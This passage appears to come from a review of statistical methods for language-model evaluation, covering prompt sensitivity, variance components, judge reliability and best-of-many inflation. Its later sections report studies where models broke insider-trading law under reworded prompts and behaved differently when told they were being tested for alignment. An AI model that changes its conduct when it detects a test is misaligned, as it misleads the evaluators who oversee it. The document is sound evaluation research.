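| Correlation of the averages with real product differences | 0.74 | 0.44 |

Across individual sessions, the predictions with and without this shift would still correlate at 0.98. The real predictions changed more than that, but changes that differ from session to session mostly cancel out in the average.

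Gupta and Kamble found that the shift on Coveo was unrelated to the products' actual rates, so it only added noise to the ranking. This explanation is incomplete for YooChoose, where Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 ranked the products worse with a shared prompt even though sharing did not raise the correlation between either model's predictions. Each product had only one shared prompt, so the researchers could not tell whether a second run would have produced a different shift.

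Joint querying helped when the prompt put different products side by side. Rankings were better in all 15 cases when each prompt contained statistical summaries of 40 products instead of one. A shift that affects all the products equally doesn't change their ranking, and the other products may help the model judge what is unusual for that shop. This method needed 125 calls per model and data set, compared with 80,000 for separate sessions. The wording mattered far less than the protocol. In a test with GPT-5.6 on 280 other products, two paraphrases of the prompt changed the rank correlation by less than 0.01.

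Predictions that will be compared can therefore share a prompt, but those that will be averaged are better spread over many prompts. Asking one simulated respondent 16 questions together is fairly safe for estimating public opinion, because any shift affects only that respondent's answers, and shifts in different directions cancel over thousands of respondents. Simulating 80 respondents in one prompt would carry the same risk as the 80 sessions. A respondent's total on a six-item scale is also at risk, because a shift across all six items looks just like a real difference in attitude.

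### Questionnaires about the model itself

Researchers also give personality and value questionnaires to models without a persona, to describe the models' own tendencies. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times each. Repeated runs agreed well, and a classifier could identify the model from its pattern of answers and refusals about 84% of the time.

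A second version of the instructions changed the scores and the refusals, and the size of the changes depended on the model and the questionnaire. Scores on a questionnaire about moral values changed most, while those on social dominance and sadistic impulses were fairly stable. The researchers collected responses to the two versions more than two months apart, so model updates may have caused some of the change.

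After up to five attempts, 13% of the items had no valid answer. The rate was 17% in English and 9% in Chinese; for Kimi K2, it was 34% in English and 6% in Chinese. Shao and colleagues calculated each score from the items the model answered, so two scores on the same scale can be based on different questions.

Other studies also find these questionnaires sensitive to how they are presented. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of measuring a model's personality and found that, when the wording changed, questionnaire scores varied most and a measure based on the network's internal activity varied least. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a 2023 study that reworded an anxiety questionnaire and shuffled its answer options, and found acceptable reliability for only 6 of 12 models.

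*The Unsampled Truth* (2026) adds that the spread in scores across wordings means little unless it is compared with how much models differ on the trait of interest. A 2-point shift from rewording hardly matters when models differ by 20 points, but it makes their ranking unreliable when they differ by 1.

### What a match with human data supports

A silicon sample can match real people on each person's answers, on the distribution of answers to each question, or on how answers to different questions are related. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) notes that most evaluations work question by question. It cites Park and colleagues, who simulated Americans using interviews and acknowledge that a model can predict a person's answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes vary together across the sample.

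*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that simulated surveys estimated average opinion in Singapore on immigration and ethical norms surprisingly well, but got the spread of opinions and the relationships between them wrong. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) cites audits that found too little variation within groups.

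A configuration that matches one group of people may also fail to match another. Cummins picked the configuration that did best on half of the respondents and tested it on the other half. For the two psychological scales, the error in the correlation rose from 0.003 to 0.381, largely because each half had only about 42 people. For the election data, the agreement fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

A successful check therefore supports one protocol (the model, persona, wording and way of asking) for similar people and similar questions, and only on the criterion the researcher tested. Wider claims need success on many sets of questions. Cummins cites work by Hewitt and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, although they tended to be too large. This is a good reason to expect useful predictions for another experiment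 of that kind, but it is no evidence that GPT-4 can recover the correlation between two attitudes.

Such checks require human data. They are hardest to do for vulnerable or hard-to-reach groups, which are among the groups researchers most hope to simulate.

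## Splitting the variance and computing confidence intervals

The confidence interval that evaluators report around a score usually accounts for only one source of uncertainty, such as the limited number of questions. But the score also varies with the prompt wording, the judge and the run, so an interval that leaves these out is too narrow. With generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational tests in a 1972 book, evaluators can measure several of these sources in one experiment and predict how much the error would shrink with more questions, prompts or judges.

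### A score as a sum of effects

Suppose a model answers many questions, and several judges mark each answer more than once under several wordings of their instructions. The theory writes each mark as

$$Y_{ivjr}=\mu+\alpha_i+\phi_v+\lambda_j+(\alpha\phi)_{iv}+(\alpha\lambda)_{ij}+(\phi\lambda)_{vj}+\varepsilon_{ivjr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is how far item $i$ lies above or below it, $\phi_v$ is how much wording $v$ raises or lowers all the marks, and $\lambda_j$ is how lenient judge $j$ is. The terms in brackets are interactions; for example, $(\alpha\phi)_{iv}$ is large when a wording raises the mark on one item and lowers it on another. The last term, $\varepsilon$, covers differences between repeated runs and anything else the formula leaves out, such as the effect of the other items in a batch.

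If the effects are independent, the variance of a single mark is the sum of their variances, which are called variance components. Messing uses such a model, with additional terms for temperature.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applies the method in two steps to 120 essays by learners of Chinese, marked by two people and seven language models. A pilot, called a G study, estimates the variance components. A projection, called a D study, uses them to calculate the error of other designs. The human marks were more reliable overall than the models' marks, and combining the two improved reliability.

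Suppose a pilot study uses 100 questions, each asked under the same four prompts. The four average scores will differ even if no prompt is better overall, because each prompt helps on some questions and hurts on others. If these item-specific effects and the run noise together have a variance of 0.08, they add 0.08/100 = 0.0008 to the variance of the four averages. If the averages have a variance of 0.0017, the remaining 0.0009 is the estimate of the prompt component. In practice, statistical software estimates all the components at once.

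The projection divides each component by the number of things averaged over. For $N$ items, each asked once under each of $V$ prompts, and no judge, the variance of the mean is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×prompt}}+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{NV}$$

More questions shrink the first and last terms. Only more prompts shrink the middle one.

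### Why more questions can make an interval worse

Suppose a pilot finds an item variance of 0.12, a prompt variance of 0.0009, and a variance of 0.08 for the combined item-by-prompt interaction and residual. These figures would be consistent with a model that gets about 72% of questions right. The prompts' average scores have a standard deviation of √0.0009, or 3 percentage points.

With 1,000 questions and one prompt, the variance of the mean is

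$$\frac{0.12}{1000}+\frac{0.0009}{1}+\frac{0.08}{1000}=0.0011$$

Its square root, the standard error, is 3.3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, or about 6.5 points.

For an evaluator who has tried only one prompt, the scores on the 1,000 questions have a variance of 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20, so the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.20/1000), or 1.4 points. This figure omits the prompt's overall effect, which shifts every question's score together and leaves the spread between questions unchanged.

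| Questions | Prompts | True standard error (points) | Naive standard error (points) | Naive 95% intervals that contain the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.45 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.8 | | |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 questions barely improves the estimate but makes the naive interval much narrower, so it misses the target more often. Asking 1,000 questions with each of five prompts takes half as many calls as asking 10,000 questions with one prompt, and the error is much smaller.

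Asking each question only once, with different prompts for different questions, takes even fewer calls. With five prompts and 200 questions for each, the prompt term is still 0.0009/5, and the standard error is 1.9 points for 1,000 calls. With 100 prompts and ten questions for each, the standard error is 1.4 points for the same number of calls. This design gives a good estimate of the average over prompts but little information about how any one prompt performs.

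The "true" error in the table assumes that the target quantity is average accuracy over all questions of this kind and all reasonable wordings. Other targets call for other standard errors, even with the same 1,000 answers to one prompt:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on new questions with this prompt | 1.4 |
| Average accuracy on these questions over all prompts | 3.1 |
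| Average accuracy on new questions over all prompts | 3.3 |

The naive interval is therefore correct for a company whose product uses one fixed prompt, but wrong for a claim about how well the model answers such questions in general.

The calculation also treats the prompt variance as known, but a few prompts cannot estimate it precisely. If prompt effects are normally distributed and other noise is small, a 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate with three prompts, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, gives the same warning about using only three phrasings to study a judge's instructions.

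### Where the variance lies in real evaluations

#### Safety verdicts

Messing ran a study of this kind on AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. Three judges assessed 141 responses from four models, using five prompt variants and eight runs of each. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and most of the disagreement was over a few borderline responses.

| Source | Share of the variance of the average score (%) |
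|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8 |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8 |
| Item × judge | 16.7 |
| Prompt × judge | 12.4 |
| Prompt wording | under 0.5 |

Each remaining component contributed less than 5%. The last row shows that the wording of the judge's prompt has almost no overall effect, but the row above it shows that wording does affect individual judges. A wording that makes one judge stricter can make another more lenient. These shifts largely cancel across the panel, but they still affect the results of anyone who uses a single judge.

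Three judges are too few to estimate the judge component precisely. The general pattern seems safe, though, because the judge-related terms accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance whichever judge Messing left out. Compared with one judge and one prompt, using three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design costs 120 times as much and would cut it by only about another 5%. (MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded Messing's salary for the work.)

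#### Exam questions

The results look quite different on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam scored without a judge. Messing gave three models 200 questions under four prompt variants. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the mean, while all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% between variants.

These shares apply only to that design. The prompts' share is 2.7% after averaging over four prompts. With one prompt, the prompt terms would be four times as large, or about 10% of the total. The share would be larger still on the full exam of about 14,000 questions, because adding questions doesn't reduce a prompt's overall effect.

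The share also depends on which prompts are included. A fifth variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it were cut off before they reached an answer. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt terms' share from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded the variant because all variants are supposed to ask for the same answer format. That rule is reasonable, but it means the 2.7% applies to prompts that someone has already checked, not to prompts that evaluators write quickly without ever reading the replies.

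Messing also used the components to allocate a fixed number of calls. When that number was larger, this roughly halved the error compared with asking each question once under one prompt. The gain appeared after both methods had used all 200 available questions, when only the method guided by the components could still add prompts. Someone with thousands of unused questions would probably gain less at first.

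#### Preferences between chatbots

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Messing had three judges assess 4,676 of these comparisons under five prompts, then simulated evaluators who use only one judge and one prompt. Coverage, the share of their 95% intervals that contained the target, was reasonable with 100 comparisons but fell to 78% with 2,000. As in the worked example, coverage fell because the interval kept narrowing around the average for one combination of judge and prompt.

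The target in this simulation was the average of the same 15 combinations, so the 78% does not measure how well the judges agreed with people. In a separate test by Messing, averaging over judges and prompts raised agreement with the human voter from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated answers on a scale, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared the two answers directly.

#### Agents and their software

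Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks. The model works inside a harness, a program that supplies the system prompt and tools and determines when the model runs again. Messing treated harnesses as prompt variants and reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six harnesses.

The leaderboard's intervals reflect only the variation between repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. Four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models are clearly different by those intervals. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

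A harness that helps every model equally does not affect a comparison made within that harness. But some models do relatively better in one harness than in another, and Messing estimated the standard deviation of this interaction at 3.5 points. If the interaction effects are independent between models, they alone put an uncertainty of about ±9.7 points on the difference between two models tested in one harness.

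Whether the interval should include variation between harnesses is debatable, because a different harness can give the model different tools, which goes well beyond rewording a request. Buyers need the wider interval that includes this variation if they want to know which of two models will do better in some other harness, but not if they plan to use the leaderboard's harness.

### The variance of one answer and the variance of an average

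*Brittlebench* attributes over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA to changes in the prompt, while Messing's figure for MMLU is 2.7%. Most of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the two studies measured.

*Brittlebench* looks at the variance of single answers, scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. It splits this variance into a part due to items, $D$, and a part due to prompt changes, $P$:

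$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(E_P[Y\mid D]\big)+E_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]$$

The first term is large when the model gets some questions right under nearly every prompt and others wrong under nearly every prompt. The second is large when the model's answer to the same question flips between right and wrong. These flips largely cancel out in an average over many questions.

The worked example can produce both findings from the same figures. A single answer has a variance of 0.12 + 0.0009 + 0.08 = 0.2009. *Brittlebench* would count everything except the item variance of 0.12 as prompt variance, which gives 0.0809, or 40% of the total. On 16% of questions, the model would be right under one of two prompts and wrong under the other. Averaging over 10,000 questions shrinks the 0.08 to 0.000008 but leaves the prompts' overall effect at 0.0009. That effect is less than half a percent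 of the variance of a single answer but 98% of the variance of the mean.

A prompt share of 40% for single answers is therefore almost useless for estimating the error of an average. If the prompts' standard deviation were 0.6 points instead of 3, the share would still be 40%, but the true standard error with 1,000 questions would be only 1.5 points, close to the naive 1.4. Messing found a spread of roughly 0.6 points between the four MMLU prompts.

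The detailed scores in *Brittlebench* suggest that most of its prompt variance is also of the kind that cancels. Qwen3 32B's accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks, had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points across the 15 prompt changes, which is a variance of about 0.0006. The variance of a single answer is about 0.16. Differences in average accuracy between the changes therefore account for well under 1% of the single-answer variance, although the prompt share is around half for most of the open models.

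The figure in *Brittlebench* is also higher because its prompt changes include damaging ones, such as typos and stray characters, and because its prompt share includes any run noise. The method has no separate term for a prompt's overall effect, so the prompt share alone doesn't show which part would cancel in an average.

The studies also tested different models. *Brittlebench* included small models with much lower accuracy than the three in Messing's MMLU test, so even identical methods might have given somewhat different shares.

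### Estimating the scores for many prompts

An evaluator may want to know the whole distribution of a model's scores across prompts, including the low scores that some prompts produce. Running 100 prompts on every question takes 100 times as much compute as running one. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which runs a small share of the prompt-question pairs and predicts the results for the rest.

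In its simplest form, PromptEval uses a formula from educational testing, the Rasch model. It gives each prompt $v$ a quality $\theta_v$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $\beta_i$, and sets the chance of a correct answer to

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_v-\beta_i)}}$$

With a prompt quality of 1, the model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. If a prompt has so far been tested only on hard questions and the model got half of them right, the formula gives the prompt a high quality estimate rather than a middling one. The evaluator picks combinations of prompts and questions so that each prompt and each question appears about equally often, then fits the formula to the answers. Each prompt's score combines its observed answers with the formula's predictions for the missing ones. Better versions of the method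 also predict a prompt's quality from its text or format.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on data from 15 open models, with 100 prompt templates for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They could estimate the distribution of scores across templates fairly accurately using only as many answers as it takes to run two to four templates in full. Estimating the median took the fewest answers, and estimating the extremes took more.

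The choice of template made little difference to scores averaged over all subjects, and Llama 3 70B had the highest average with every template. Within a single subject, though, scores with the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points.

Item-specific flips could explain most of this. With an average of about 246 questions per subject and the residual variance of 0.08 from the worked example, flips alone would give the templates' scores in one subject a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The best and worst of 100 such scores would then be about 9 points apart, even if no template were better overall. So the highest-scoring template in a subject may have no advantage on new questions in that subject. Consistent with this, for most of the models, the templates that did well in one subject often did not do well in another.

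Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, take a simpler approach that does not need a formula for correct answers. They assume that every prompt with the same meaning is equally likely, and ask how many randomly chosen prompts are enough. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as an error of at most 0.01 with a probability of at least 0.9.
2. Define the set of equivalent prompts.
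3. Run one fairly cheap model on a large number of them, such as 100, and find how many prompts a random subset needs before its mean and variance stay within the tolerance.
4. Test every model on that number of prompts, and report the distribution of scores.

In the worked example, with 1,000 fixed questions, estimating the mean this precisely would take about 27 prompts. The recipe tends to give a number that is somewhat too small, because it compares each subset with the full set of 100 prompts it came from. The average over a subset of 90 would nearly match the full set's average, whatever the true average was.

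Lior and colleagues applied the recipe to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks. The score distributions often overlapped, so a different choice of prompt could have changed the models' ranking. The number of prompts needed varied with the benchmark and the model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed at least as many as the 70-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the number needed for a small model is a safe estimate for a larger one from the same family.

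PromptEval and ReliableEval keep the questions fixed, so their distributions describe only how scores vary between prompts on one test. A confidence interval for new questions must also include the item variance.

### Which prompts belong in the population?

Every method in this section treats the tested prompts as a sample from a larger population, but studies rarely say what that population is. Maia Polo and colleagues list the choice of prompts as an open question. That choice can affect the results more than the statistical method does. For example, adding the fifth MMLU prompt raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%.

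One option is to build the population explicitly. Habba, Arviv and colleagues, in *DOVE* (2025), a collection of more than 250 million model predictions, combined five features of a multiple-choice prompt:

| Feature | Number of versions |
|---|---|
| Labels on the options | 6 |
| Separator between the options | 7 |
| Order of the options | 6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 13 |
| No worked examples, or five | 2 |

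Multiplying these gives 6,552 prompts for each question. Anyone can reproduce such a population, but it gives every combination the same weight, and nobody has shown that people use these prompts equally often.

The choice of features can also produce extreme scores. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, an OLMo model's accuracy ranged from 1% to 99%. One of the six option orders in *DOVE* always puts the correct answer first, which a real user could not do without already knowing the answer. A model that always chose the first option would score 100% in that order, so part of the range may come from the model preferring a particular position.

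The usual prompt for a benchmark isn't a random draw from such a population either. In 35 of the 57 MMLU subjects, Mistral 7B's score with the original prompt was more than one standard deviation above its average over all the prompts. If that is common, published scores tend to be higher than a typical wording would give, and adding questions cannot remove this bias.

Habba and colleagues found some questions that a model answered correctly under every prompt and others that it always got wrong. Prompt variance comes from the questions in between, so a test of mostly very easy and very hard questions will make a model look stable across prompts.

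What a percentile means also depends on the population of templates. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the 5th percentile of scores shows what a user with no prompt-writing skill can expect, and the 95th what an expert could achieve. This would be true if the templates resembled what novices and experts write, but their MMLU templates differ mainly in formatting. The 5th percentile therefore describes an unlucky choice of punctuation and layout better than it describes a novice. Estimating novices' results would require a sample of prompts written by novices, including their typos.

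### How much a judge's instructions matter

Prompt wording affects models used as judges as well as the models they assess. Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, 100 versions of the instructions for AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. Some versions led to higher scores for all four models tested, but the ranking changed in 36% of the versions. The four models had similar abilities, so a small shift was enough to reorder them.

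In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose between pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict on that pair. In a smaller test, rewording the instructions while keeping their meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases.

The 25% figure is weak evidence that wording matters. The test covered ten questions and two judges, so 25% is about five cases. Each majority came from 20 runs, and if a judge is evenly split on a pair, two majorities will often differ by chance. The order of the two answers also varied at random between the main runs, so some of the 13.6% may come from the answers' positions rather than random sampling. Yagubyan chose pairs that were close in quality, and judges should be more consistent when one answer is clearly better.

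Zhu points out that a study with one judge and one prompt cannot estimate the effect of either, because neither varies, and that common reliability statistics can hide this problem. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points and calculated KR-20, a statistic for how consistently the items of a test measure the same thing. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so the low value was not evidence of a poor judge. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

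#### Changing the whole judging protocol

The largest study of judging protocols is Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, based on 350,000 judgments. Anand measures how well a benchmark separates systems (models together with their prompts). The important interaction is between system and judge, because one judge may favour certain systems and another judge may favour others. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, the share of the variance in average scores that reflects stable differences between systems is

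$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}+\sigma^2_{\text{system×judge}}}$$

The formula does not include the number of questions, so asking more questions cannot raise the share above this ceiling. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the ceiling was 0.60 when Anand counted all nine judges, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With the six current judges, it rose to 0.80, the minimum that researchers often want.

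Changing the instructions helped more than adding judges. Anand first used a general rubric with a scale from 0 to 5. Switching to MT-Bench's own template, which has a scale from 1 to 10 and reference answers for some questions, reduced the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 questions from 18 to 3. Anand changed the rubric, the scale and the reference answers together, so their separate effects are unknown. The reference answers are the most likely cause because they give the judge information it may not have had. If so, the improvement came from better information and is little evidence about the effect of wording.

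Asking which of two answers is better, instead of asking for a score, raised the ceiling to 0.99 in a smaller test with 11 systems. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so each pair should be presented in both orders.

Anand's analysis also shows that what counts as error depends on the choice of target. It treats one model under three prompts as three systems, so the effect of those prompts is part of what the benchmark is meant to detect. Messing would count that effect as error.

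Caching nearly spoiled the estimate of run noise. The service that passed requests to the judges had stored earlier replies, and at first 99.8% of the repeated calls returned an exact copy. If Anand had not noticed this, the judges would have appeared almost perfectly consistent across runs.

#### Errors that judges share

Generalizability theory measures disagreement, so it cannot detect an error that every judge makes under every prompt. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with each other than with those of trained human observers.

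Hardy and Kim also compared the ratings with a statistical estimate of how much each teacher's students had learned, and split the error the same way Messing splits the variance of a score. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error. Combining the models' ratings worsened the match with student learning.

Some of the other 85% is not due to model failure, because estimates of a teacher's effect on learning are noisy and part of one lesson may reveal little about a whole year of teaching. But the result means that trying more models and prompts could remove only a small part of the error.

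## Choosing and reporting a protocol for evaluations

An evaluator who has run a model under several prompts has to decide which score to report. The average over the prompts describes typical performance. The highest score is a better guide to what the model can do, and the lowest score is a better guide to what a user can rely on. A company that will always use one prompt needs only the score for that prompt.

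### The target can change the winner

Suppose two models have the following accuracies (in percent) under five prompts that ask for the same thing, and a company plans to use prompt B in its product.

| | Model X | Model Y | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 90 | 82 | X |
| Prompt B (the company's) | 80 | 78 | X |
| Prompt C | 74 | 76 | Y |
| Prompt D | 70 | 76 | Y |
| Prompt E | 56 | 73 | Y |
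| Average | 74 | 77 | Y |
| Best | 90 | 82 | X |
| Worst | 56 | 73 | Y |

The company should choose X, although Y is better on average. A business whose customers write their own prompts should probably choose Y, which never scores below 73%.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argued for matching the metric to the purpose of the evaluation. They recommend the highest score for someone building one application around a fixed prompt, and the average for a model's developers, who want to know how well it copes with rewording. For a platform that offers many different tasks, they combine the highest score $M$ and the average $A$, both written as fractions:

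$$\text{combined score}=M\times[1-(M-A)]$$

Model X gets 0.90 × 0.84 = 0.76 and model Y gets 0.82 × 0.95 = 0.78. The formula is one reasonable compromise among many. A milder penalty for the gap between $M$ and $A$ could reverse a result this close.

The choice of metric mattered in their data, which covered 20 models and 39 tasks. On most tasks, the top three models under the benchmark's original prompt were not the top three by average or by highest score. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B tied for the highest score on any single paraphrase, 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15% over all the paraphrases. These are old models, and a program marked the answers, so badly formatted replies may account for some of the low scores, as Hua and colleagues found on other benchmarks.

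The best and worst scores also depend on how many prompts the evaluator tries. If prompt scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest of 5 will be about 3.5 points below the average, and the lowest of 100 about 7.5 points below. A "worst-case score" therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the number of prompts. A percentile, such as the score that 95% of prompts exceed, doesn't shift systematically as the evaluator adds prompts.

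### Dangerous capabilities and everyday tendencies

Some safety tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. An attacker can try many prompts and needs only one that works, so these tests should estimate how the model performs with close to the best prompt. Testing with a weak prompt understates the danger. Similarly, an evaluator who tried only a few typical paraphrases of the rhyming task might have wrongly concluded that Falcon could hardly rhyme.

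Evaluators call the search for prompts and settings that bring out a model's ability elicitation. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends always scoring every model's answers by the same criteria. But it allows prompts to differ between models when the aim is to find out what each can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. A fair comparison then requires similar elicitation effort for each model.

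The rule for combining repeated attempts also affects what an evaluation measures. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of independent attempts at a task. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, while the chance that all ten succeed is about 0.0006%. The first figure matters if an attacker can recognize a success and ignore the failures, and the second matters to someone who needs the model to work every time.

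Failing to find a prompt that elicits an ability does not prove that the model lacks it, since a better prompt might exist. Readers can judge how strong the evidence from a negative result is only if they know how many prompts the evaluator tried and whether scores were still rising when the evaluator stopped.

Other safety tests, called "propensity" tests, measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. NAAIMES leaves them out of its guidance. These tests estimate an average over the situations in which people will use the model, weighted by how common each situation is, and a single prompt can give a badly wrong estimate. *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025) tested models on a scenario about insider trading. Surface changes alone, such as paraphrased sentences or different formatting, raised the rate at which three models broke the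 law from 0% to 70–88%. Variations in wording and grammar had the largest effect. One scenario can't establish how common such swings are, but a developer who had tested only one of these wordings could have reported either figure in good faith.

Rare triggers are especially easy to miss. Suppose that 1% of the wordings people use lead to a violation 80% of the time, and the rest never do. The overall rate is 0.8%, or 8,000 violations in a million uses. An evaluator who picks one wording at random and runs it a thousand times has a 99% chance of picking a harmless one and seeing no violations. With 20 random wordings, the chance of including a bad one is still only 18%, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. For a test like this, evaluators should spend their budget on new wordings before repeated runs.

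### Prompts that look like tests

Even a varied set of prompts will give the wrong rate if they all look like tests and the model behaves differently when tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios combined high and low values of five factors, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Half of the prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

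That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. It also reduced the number of models most affected by the chance of success from 17 to 8, and increased the number most affected by civilian victims from 3 to 12. With the test sentence, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered almost exactly zero whatever the scenario, so its ratings contained almost no information about its priorities.

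The sentence reveals both that the model is being tested and which quality the tester is looking for. Some of the drop may come from models treating it as an instruction to be humane, and Chupilkin notes that the experiment can't separate the effects of "tested", "alignment" and "human values". A control sentence announcing a test of something irrelevant would have helped separate them. Under either explanation, it is worth varying whether the prompt discloses a test's purpose and measuring the effect.

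Other work from 2026 also suggests caution about the cause. *PRISM* found that differences in results between prompts that mention monitoring and prompts that don't came largely from other changes in wording, so the two versions need to differ only in the cue. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports refusal rates 7.5 to 13.0 percentage points higher on prompts labelled as evaluations than on those labelled as ordinary use, but prompts written for tests may contain more objectionable requests.

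Making evaluations more realistic is the obvious way to keep models from recognizing them as tests, but it is hard to do. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that prompts in the writing style of AI researchers made models more likely to judge that they were being tested, even when the instructions said otherwise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) adds that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report any remarks a model makes about being tested, and warns that a model may notice the test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a frontier model made such remarks so often that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of its alignment.

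### Reporting the best of many tries

Anyone who tries several configurations and reports the highest score will usually report a score that is too high, because the winner tends to owe part of its lead to luck. If $K$ equally good configurations have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected inflation is

$$E[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)]\times\sigma$$

where the $Z$s are draws from a standard normal distribution. The first factor is 1.16 for five configurations, 2.0 for 27 and 2.5 for 100. An evaluator who reports the best of five prompts whose scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, therefore adds about 2.3 points to the score.

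Messing applied the formula to Chatbot Arena with $K=27$ because Singh and colleagues had documented 27 private variants of Meta's Llama 4 on the site before the model's launch. Only the top score was made public. Arena ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 56 points means winning about 58% of comparisons. Messing estimated how many points a developer would gain by choosing the best of 27 equally good variants, first with the study's comparisons (a median of 163 per model) and then with 3,464 votes per model, the real site's median at launch.

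| Who decides the comparisons | Gain in the study (Elo) | Projected gain at launch (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One judge model, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| One judge model, five prompts | 46 | |
| Three judge models, one prompt | 46 | |
| Three judge models, five prompts | 32 | 7 |

Collecting more votes removes most of the noise in human voting. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so noise of 45 points at 163 votes would fall to about 10 at 3,464. More comparisons help much less with a single judge and a single prompt, because the judge's particular biases affect every comparison.

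The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the 27 variants are equally good. If their true ratings varied as much as the noise, about half of the winner's lead would be real, and the inflation with one judge and one prompt would fall from 56 to about 40 points.

Retesting the winning protocol on new data removes the part of its advantage that came from luck. NAAIMES advises splitting a benchmark into a handful of questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for a final score, and never looking at the last group while tuning. The final score is less precise as a result, since a score on a fifth of the questions has more than twice the standard error of a score on all of them. NAAIMES notes that the percentages are a rule of thumb, and with a large benchmark the tuning set can be a much smaller share. Retesting on new questions doesn't remove a judge's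 preference for the winning style, so a new judge has to check for that.

#### Choosing labels until the result appears

Selection can also distort research that uses models to label texts. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. The conclusion was wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the most capable models they tried, and for about half with small models.

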